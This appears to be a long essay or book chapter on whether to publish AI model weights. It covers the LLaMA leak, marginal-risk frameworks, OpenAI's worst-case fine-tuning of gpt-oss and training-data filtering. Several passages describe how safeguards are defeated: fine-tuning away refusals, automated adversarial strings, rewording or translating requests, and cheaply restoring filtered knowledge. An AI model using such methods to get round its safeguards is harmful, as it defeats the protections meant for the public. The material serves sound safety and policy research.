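### Why many AI harms have no patch

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, noticed how much both sides were borrowing from computer security. They ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether a publication helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others stop them.

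How much attackers gain from publication depends on what they would have known anyway and whether they can use what they learn. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A government with its own AI researchers would have gained little from GPT-2's weights, and someone who couldn't run the code would have gained nothing. A gang of fraudsters would have gained a lot if it had one competent programmer but couldn't afford the $50,000 needed to replicate the model.

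Defenders benefit from disclosure only if a defence exists and they can afford to distribute it. Software meets both conditions unusually well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for owners to stop using master keys.

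Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI harms are more like the locks. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few people would want to give up. Warning the public helps somewhat, as Zhang argued, but people who learn to distrust everything will also distrust what is true.

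Detectors are the obvious substitute for a patch, and publishing a model can help people build them. But attackers can also run a detector on their own output and discard whatever it catches. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many such articles. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch the fake executive, someone would have had to monitor ordinary telephone calls and put up with false alarms.

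Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out the scientific and economic benefits of openness. Citing Nick Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness in AI, they also acknowledge that withholding research makes oversight harder, because outsiders need to know what the labs are working on to hold them accountable.

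Shevlane and Dafoe's treatment of replication is more debatable. Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because somebody else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore that argument and ask what rule the whole field should follow. That makes sense when most of the field might adopt the rule, and several developers did copy OpenAI's caution in 2019. But two students didn't, and after they published, OpenAI's restraint protected very little.

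### Structured access

A developer that releases only part of a model may find that no part is both useful and safe. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot, which could still produce offensive replies.

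In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Shevlane proposes that developers let people use the tool through an online service without giving them the information, so that nobody can escape the developer's controls by altering a private copy.

GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through its own service in 2020, was an early example. OpenAI allowed uses it considered safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and decided on uses like social media posts case by case. It could watch for violations, block the people responsible and change the rules later. The staged release of GPT-2 gave it none of these powers. Smaller versions were also a crude safeguard, since they were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. (Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a later restricted release.)

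Shevlane wanted researchers to be able to use the same arrangement. An outside scientist could send the developer a program to analyse the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. In principle, this would address much of the critics' complaint about GPT-2 without a public release.

One worry is that the developer decides who may do what with the model, and has products to sell. Shevlane replies that publishing a model doesn't distribute that power either. Each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it, and people who are already powerful may gain the most. Employees, for example, can't put their boss under AI surveillance. He would have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access and require developers to give outside researchers access. His argument is a good reply to people who equate openness with democracy,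 but the developer remains in charge until a government or independent body sets those rules.

### Four reasons to expect less from openness

By 2023 models were far more capable, and the fears had moved on from fake news to biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness had done much more good than harm in software and in most AI development up to then. They argue that it may do more harm than good for some highly capable models of the near future. By open-sourcing they mean publishing at least the weights and the model's architecture, so their argument covers open-weight models. They give four reasons:

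1. People with the weights can disable the safeguards, and may be able to add dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning.
2. Publication teaches attackers much more about a model's weaknesses than they could easily have found out otherwise.
3. Safety faults take a lot of time and money to investigate, and the fixes are often partial or hard to apply.
4. Fixes may not reach the people who have built on the model, so its faults spread into many products.

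Some of this is true of any downloadable model because of what weights are. The rest describes what researchers could and couldn't do in 2023.

**Disabling safeguards.** Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting one line of code. Better research can't prevent this, because whoever holds the weights decides what code to run with them. Research might, however, make trained refusals harder to remove. Seger and colleagues wrote that no method yet reliably prevented their removal, but Shevlane had already described experimental methods, including one that makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning spoils it. If such methods worked on large models, or if developers could keep dangerous abilities out of a model, the objection would be much weaker. Adding a new dangerous ability is also harder than deleting a filter, since it takes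 suitable data, computing power and skill.

Someone with a model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, and use this to search automatically for strings of characters that defeat the model's refusals. Researchers did this with two open models in 2023, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were closed. Whether such strings work on another model depends on how similar it is to the models used in the search and how well its developers have defended it.

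Defenders can run the same search, so the strength of this reason depends on how hard it is to fix the flaws they find. Anderson's proof that openness helps both sides equally assumed that somebody repairs every flaw. If nobody can repair the flaws, finding them faster doesn't help the testers, and only the attackers gain.

Faults in models were hard to fix largely because the research was immature. In 2023 developers often couldn't trace a fault to its cause inside a model, and they had no dependable way to make a model distinguish its user's instructions from hostile ones hidden in a document. Closed models had the same faults, though their developers could at least add a filter to guard against a fault they didn't understand. Other difficulties lie outside the model, such as people's trust in a familiar voice, which no advance in AI safety will change.

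Openness might also help to produce the missing fixes by giving interpretability researchers the access they need. Seger and colleagues discounted this benefit because interpretability methods were still too immature to use on the largest models. That reason becomes weaker as the methods improve, because safety research then loses more when the strongest models are closed.

Safety updates to models, like software patches, work only if people install them. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often stops that person from doing something. An artist who wants an image generator to produce nudes has a reason to keep the old version, and a criminal has a stronger one. Better safety research wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, although honest users might switch if the new version were also more capable.

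### The alternatives and their limits

Seger and colleagues recommend holding back the riskiest models at first and getting the benefits of openness in other ways. A developer could release successively stronger versions through its own service and watch how people use them. If it has to add many safeguards, that is a strong sign against publishing the weights, because users could then remove them all. This improves on the staged release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI published the weights of each version and could not take them back.

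Vetted researchers could fine-tune a model through a special service, or download it under conditions. Either arrangement can fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers could also pay members of the public to report safety faults. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they contained little that its own testers hadn't already noticed.

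Seger and colleagues want outside auditors for the strongest models. They worry that developers will choose friendly ones, so they suggest making audits mandatory and sending the reports to the public or a government body. They also suggest that a panel representing several interests decide which researchers get access. Even well-chosen researchers can study only what the developer permits. They may not know which permissions to request, and a developer has little incentive to tell them everything it suspects about its own model.

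## Llama in 2023 and the measurement of added risk

A developer can try to get some of the benefits of openness by giving a model's weights only to researchers who apply for them. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, but a week later the weights leaked and anybody could download them. Meta chose to publish the weights of the next version. Other researchers then asked how much such a release adds to the harm people could already do, and found that hardly anyone had measured it.

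### The leak

Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers had the resources to train or run the largest language models, and that this was holding back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. LLaMA was small enough for many more of them to use. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed it for noncommercial research and granted access case by case.

On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people copy files directly from each other's computers, so a company has no central copy to take down. This was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, according to a Vice report cited in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023).

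The leak didn't require breaking into Meta's computers, because Meta had already sent the weights out. It is therefore poor evidence about how well a company can guard weights that stay on its own machines, but much better evidence about conditional downloads, which Seger and colleagues still listed later that year among the alternatives to open release. With conditional downloads, the developer has to trust every recipient, because any one of them can defeat the restrictions by leaking the weights.

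In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They said Meta should have expected the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they said LLaMA had written a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators conceded that people had also used ChatGPT for malware and fraud, and that open models allow research that closed ones don't. But they thought a company could correct a centralised model more effectively, at least for now.

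They also complained that Meta had published much less about LLaMA's safety than OpenAI had about its closed model GPT-4. The knowledge-imbalance objection usually counts against closed models, but here it applied to the more open one. People can't learn from a model's weights which tests, if any, the developer ran.

### Llama 2 and the argument over it

Zuckerberg didn't comment on the letter but told employees that Meta remained committed to open research, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 and let anyone download the weights for research or commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. It now argued that openness was safer because outside developers and researchers could test the models and solve problems quickly "as a community".

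Meta had also prepared this release more carefully. Its staff and outside testers tried hostile prompts on the chat versions, and Meta used the results in further training. Users could still remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report, later confirmed this.

Llama 2 was not open source in the strict sense. Its licence required any company with 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and barred everyone from using the model to improve rival language models. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) quoted an analyst who thought that giving away a capable model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. So Meta, like the competitors that kept their weights secret, had a commercial reason for its decision.

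On 29 September, protesters outside Meta's building in San Francisco called its publishing of model weights "irreversible proliferation" and demanded that it stop, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). A month later President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the next day Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an open letter defending openness, according to New America's *Responsible Use* (2023).

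More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had copied GPT-2. The signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm.

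Few serious opponents thought that. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back some highly capable models, at least at first, and the signatories of Mozilla's statement admitted that they disagreed among themselves about how to release models, so the two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. The statement also appealed to experience ("time and time again") without naming a case, and the history of public software is more mixed than it implied. On the other side, the senators had blamed LLaMA for writing a begging letter that any fraudster could write without a model.

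### Six steps for assessing added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed settling such disputes by assessing only the marginal risk of each danger, meaning the harm that openness adds. For example, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that access to a language model did not significantly increase the information available to a would-be attacker who already had internet access.

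The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws.

1. **Identify the threat.** An assessor has to say who would do what, and with what resources. In this case, anyone from a lone hacker to a government might use a model to find flaws to exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had the advantage of needing only one flaw. They also had free toolkits, and fuzzers, which bombard a program with awkward inputs until something breaks.
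3. **Describe the defences without open models.** Organisations layer their defences so that one flaw is not enough to get in. They can also run the attackers' tools on their own systems first, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a developer monitoring its customers can't easily tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work.
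5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Google was already using language models to improve its fuzzing of public code and to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access than attackers to the systems they are protecting.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically.

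They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in February 2024, when their demonstration was to show ChatGPT and Llama 2 a short piece of faulty code. Both models detected that the code copied data without checking its length, a mistake similar to the one behind Heartbleed.

Later models have made this finding out of date, though most of the questions behind it still apply. By 2026 the best closed models could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that open models were only months behind in cyberattack skills. The lack of known cases in step four is therefore no longer reassuring, and the assumption in step six that better models would not change the balance needs fresh evidence. It is still difficult to tell attackers from honest programmers, and defenders still have better access to their own systems.

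The same six steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but an open image model can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and then users with no skill can produce as many pictures as they like. The models run on an ordinary laptop, and users can easily get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. They recommended acting against versions built to make such images and against the distribution of the images, since nobody could recall the models.

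These two results are a good reason to assess each danger separately. Neither the image models nor the language models could be recalled. This had led to clear harm with the image models but had made no detectable difference with the language models.

### What the earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only one, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. It established how common such material had been before, traced most of it to an openly available family of image models, and examined why the possible defences fell short.

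By their scoring, four of the seven studies had no adequate evidence for step four, the marginal risk itself, and two had only some. For example, a study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine whether writing was the expensive part. Distributing propaganda through fake accounts without getting caught probably costs more. The paper by Seger and colleagues, also among these six, discussed malware without comparing open models with closed ones or with what a criminal could find online.

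Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study may describe a real danger without showing that openness makes it worse. The survey is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims about the harm of open weights, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

At least nine of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement, and one of them worked at Meta. This matters because the framework requires anyone worried about a new model to complete six steps to demonstrate a risk, while a developer that wants to publish it doesn't have to complete any. It would be fairer for developers to have to do the same analysis before releasing a highly capable model, and nothing in the framework prevents that.

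The framework is also not enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing added risks against added benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Four claims about closed models

A few months later, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued more directly for openness in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They suspected that market leaders exaggerated the risks of openness for commercial reasons, and disputed four claims in favour of closed models.

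One argument against open models is that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. Eiras and colleagues replied that users also get past closed models' safeguards, by rewording requests, translating them into another language or fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. But they cited several studies that found closed models safer overall. Their examples show that closed safeguards fail, but not that they fail about as often as open ones, which would have to be true for openness not to reduce safety. Eiras and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as methods improved. That depends largely on whether developers can make open weights resist tampering.

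Eiras and colleagues also denied that a developer can always withdraw access to a closed model. Hackers may steal it, competitors may copy its behaviour, and some customers, such as governments, run it on their own computers. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that it had been running itself. These exceptions do little to strengthen the case for open models, because Eiras and colleagues accepted that a developer can never withdraw published weights. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can still usually cut off most users.

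Supporters of closure often add that governments can use regulation to make closed developers behave safely. Eiras and colleagues pointed to closed models with poor safeguards or none, and to criminals who build and sell their own models. They worried that rules would mostly burden legitimate users. They are right that regulation won't reach a criminal gang, but a gang that can't afford to train a capable model has to get the weights from somebody who can. Rules for the few companies able to train the strongest models could therefore affect criminals indirectly.

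The remaining claim was that the developer must deal with every safety problem. Eiras and colleagues answered that harm also depends on the user's resources and on other protections. Instructions for a chemical weapon are of little use without chemicals and equipment, and others, from internet providers to the police, also help protect victims from malicious users. This is a sound point about weapons, but it is less reassuring for hacking or fake images, where an attacker needs only a computer. The claim they answered is also extreme, since one can expect a developer to do its share without expecting it to do everything.

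The most useful evidence from Eiras and colleagues may be their survey of 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023. Weights and inference code were open about as often as closed, but training data and the code and data for safety tests were mostly closed. Many developers had published a model but withheld material that would help outsiders check whether it was safe. Eiras and colleagues wanted developers to publish more of this material voluntarily.

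Their argument covers models not radically more capable than those of early 2024. A longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, extended it to far more capable systems. They thought openness would help researchers learn to align such systems, but called the debate about them highly speculative. The models of late 2026 are so much stronger than those of early 2024 that the narrower argument no longer clearly applies to them.

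### Why the US government chose to monitor

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. On 30 July 2024 it chose the second in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (NTIA, 2024), recommending that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of existing models. It kept open the option of restricting some classes of model later.

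NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA looked at marginal risk, to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives that posed similar risks.

NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, because a weapon-maker still needs materials, a laboratory and skill. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that models might help most with phishing and similar tricks in the near term.

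NTIA weighed these uncertain harms against some benefits. Universities and nonprofits could study the safety of models they could not afford to build. Companies could use a model for cyber defence without sending sensitive data to its developer. Outside auditors could check a developer's safety claims. NTIA considered access to the weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough testing.

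NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan, which was that evidence justifying restrictions on a model might appear only after someone had developed or released it, when nobody could recall the weights. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if the government could predict exactly how well future models would perform.

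Part of the remedy was to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If a dangerous ability usually appears in a closed model first, officials can study it there and decide what to do before an open model has it. This works well when the delay is a year but badly when it is short. The delay Raschka measured in December 2026 would give an agency about three months to notice a danger, measure it, agree on a rule and enforce it. Monitoring was defensible in 2024, but it now requires governments to act much faster.

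### The rising baseline

The main objection to measuring marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Successive developers can each show truthfully that their model adds little risk to that of the models already available, yet these small additions can add up to a large one.

Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack, and each new open model raises the number by 5 per cent. The first model adds 50 people. After fifteen models there are about 2,080, more than double the original number, though no single release added more than 100. All fifteen developers could have correctly reported that their model's marginal risk was small.

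The framework of Kapoor and colleagues can handle this better than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its second and third steps concern a world without open foundation models, so earlier open releases don't belong in the baseline. The fourth step lets the assessor choose other comparisons, including hypothetical ones, such as the same model offered only through a paid service. An assessor could therefore keep the baseline at 1,000 people and report that open models had together added 1,080.

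The moving baseline is still the right one for some decisions. If fifteen similar models are already public, a developer that withholds a sixteenth prevents very little, however large the total added risk has become. The total matters more to a government, which can make a rule for all the developers under its control, though the rule may not reach enough of them. The best open-weight model in December 2026 came from a Chinese company, and an American limit on publication would not have stopped it.

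A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use every year, since assessors have to estimate what 2026 would have been like without open models. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to compare it with the newest rival instead. It would be better for someone other than the developer to choose the baseline and to publish the cumulative added risk beside the added risk of each release.

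### Meta's change of course

Meta later became more cautious about open releases. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

Safety may not be the whole explanation, just as it wasn't when Meta gave Llama 2 away. A company trying to catch up can gain a lot by giving its model to everyone, but it may see less reason to do so once it has spent heavily on a model it hopes to sell.

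## gpt-oss in 2025 and attempts to make open weights safe

Six years after GPT-2, OpenAI again had to decide whether a language model was safe to publish. In August 2025 it let anyone download the weights of two models called gpt-oss. It was already well known that users could remove an open model's refusals, so OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous gpt-oss would be without them. Other researchers were attempting the more ambitious task of building an open model that had never learned the dangerous material. The separability argument depends heavily on whether anyone can build such a model.

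### OpenAI's worst-case test

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and can run on a single high-end processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training it took 2.1 million processor-hours. Few criminals could afford that, but fine-tuning costs far less. Developers of other recent open models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released model, while a determined attacker would use an altered one.

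Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. When they trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles. OpenAI released neither version.

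OpenAI judged the results against a danger level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that level, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 was presumably below it too. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to estimate how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add.

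The biology version was better at answering questions than at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (a fifth of experts did better) | Higher |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (the median expert) | Lower |
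| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (a fifth of experts did better) | Lower |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On the know-how questions, the fine-tuned model and o3 were about a point apart. Wallace and colleagues reported that gpt-oss was ahead, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it was 1.2 points behind. In further tests, the nonprofit SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

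The version fine-tuned for hacking came within three points of o3 on professional-level puzzles. But none of the models could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Fine-tuning hardly helped, partly because gpt-oss never refused these tasks to begin with. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking, as it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

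Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group agreed that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High capability level, and OpenAI published the weights.

### What the test could not show

The scores show the best that OpenAI's staff could do in mid-2025 with the data and methods they had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also acknowledged that other researchers had got better results from models by giving them more elaborate tools. An attacker might also add back some of the biology texts that OpenAI had removed.

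A more basic problem is that people can apply any later advance in fine-tuning, or in the software around a model, to the copies of gpt-oss they have already downloaded. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian members of parliament in 2026 that tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe".

One of the test's flaws supports OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the test probably understated what those models could do and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

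An expert attacker with millions of dollars is relevant even though the danger level is about helping novices, because the expert could fine-tune the model and post the result for novices to use. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. There is no sign that anyone had also given these versions the expensive biology training.

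Petropoulos and colleagues complain that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, by its own internal rules and without outside oversight. This is mostly fair, though OpenAI did show a draft of the method to three outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers could improve the test, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors DeepSeek and Alibaba, which within weeks released open models of similar ability without publishing a comparable test.

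OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss would also soon no longer apply. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, and open models were less than a year behind closed ones. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent misuse. They also warned that a series of releases could reach that level without any single release standing out.

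### Training a model to resist tampering

One approach is to train a model so that its refusals are hard to remove. Some methods simulate attacks during training and reward the model for continuing to refuse. Others try to link harmful and harmless abilities, so that fine-tuning the model for harm makes it useless for everything.

Outsiders have usually found these defences much weaker than their inventors reported. Researchers often measure a defence's strength by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

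In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. They counted an attack as successful only if the model also kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability. At least one attack worked well on every model.

The developer has to finish its defence before the release, but an attacker can keep fine-tuning the model afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models by running the same hostile fine-tuning for longer than usual, at three different speeds. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. In most runs the defence only delayed the attacker, but one defence kept harmful behaviour low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

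One would expect this if safety training mostly makes a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in the weights. Someone who reverses that change can then use the knowledge without teaching it to the model again.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid this problem by making sure the model never acquires the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon.

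Their filter begins with a list of terms that are common in scientific papers on the topic. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps the documents that contain fewer than two, which are about 92 per cent of the total. A small AI model can then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The small model used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as the main training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this second check and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, including many harmless ones.

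They then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To test for the unwanted knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. When a filtered model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, it did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

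O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this tampering as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those added defences but taught the filtered models none of the missing biology. So a business that adapts a filtered model for its own purposes is unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

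But a filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could supply textbooks or connect the model to a search engine. Adding one of the after-training defences stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

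It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, which would still make a filtered model a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, but the researchers knew of no test of this on large models.

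OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but with less apparent effect. It reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved.

Filtering may still work despite this. A model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Wallace and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing biology. That may be true, but only because gpt-oss had already learned so much biology.

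### The price of putting it back

Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, but it costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100. It would take 305 million tokens, less than 0.06 per cent of the number used to train the model. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data would be.

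More precise filters may make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model can learn from a few sentences in an unrelated document, as GPT-2 learned some French from scraps in its English data, and deleting the whole document wastes the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger than these.

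Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in models trained on proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Restoring the lost ability also cost more in larger models, but even the largest, with 3 billion weights, needed only $47 to $79 of computing.

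If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would be roughly $44,000 to $74,000 for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. That would deter an amateur but not a well-funded group. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from small protein models by a factor of almost a thousand, but it suggests that size alone won't make a filter permanent.

Filtering can produce an open model that lacks a particular kind of knowledge when it is released. No defence added after training reliably achieves this against someone who has the weights. But the developer can't stop others from restoring the knowledge later. Other researchers are trying to make that harder. *DETER* (2026), for example, describes suppressing a subject during training so that the model needs more fine-tuning to learn it later.

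### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report much poorer results for general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) likewise found in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering may do more to prevent help with weapons than to prevent offensive text.

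A likely explanation is that specialised knowledge consists of many separate facts, most of them in documents that a filter can recognise. To restore that knowledge, an attacker has to teach the model those facts again. Being abusive takes hardly any special knowledge, so a model that can already write and recognise anger needs only a few examples to learn it. Some researchers even found that removing offensive text made models harder to train to respond properly to offensive requests. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same was true of knowledge, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than unfiltered ones did.

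Filters can also fail by being too narrow. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the model still learned something about what makes a virus virulent. A model can apparently learn part of a missing subject from related ones, so a developer may have to remove more of the harmless science around a dangerous subject to be sure of keeping it out.

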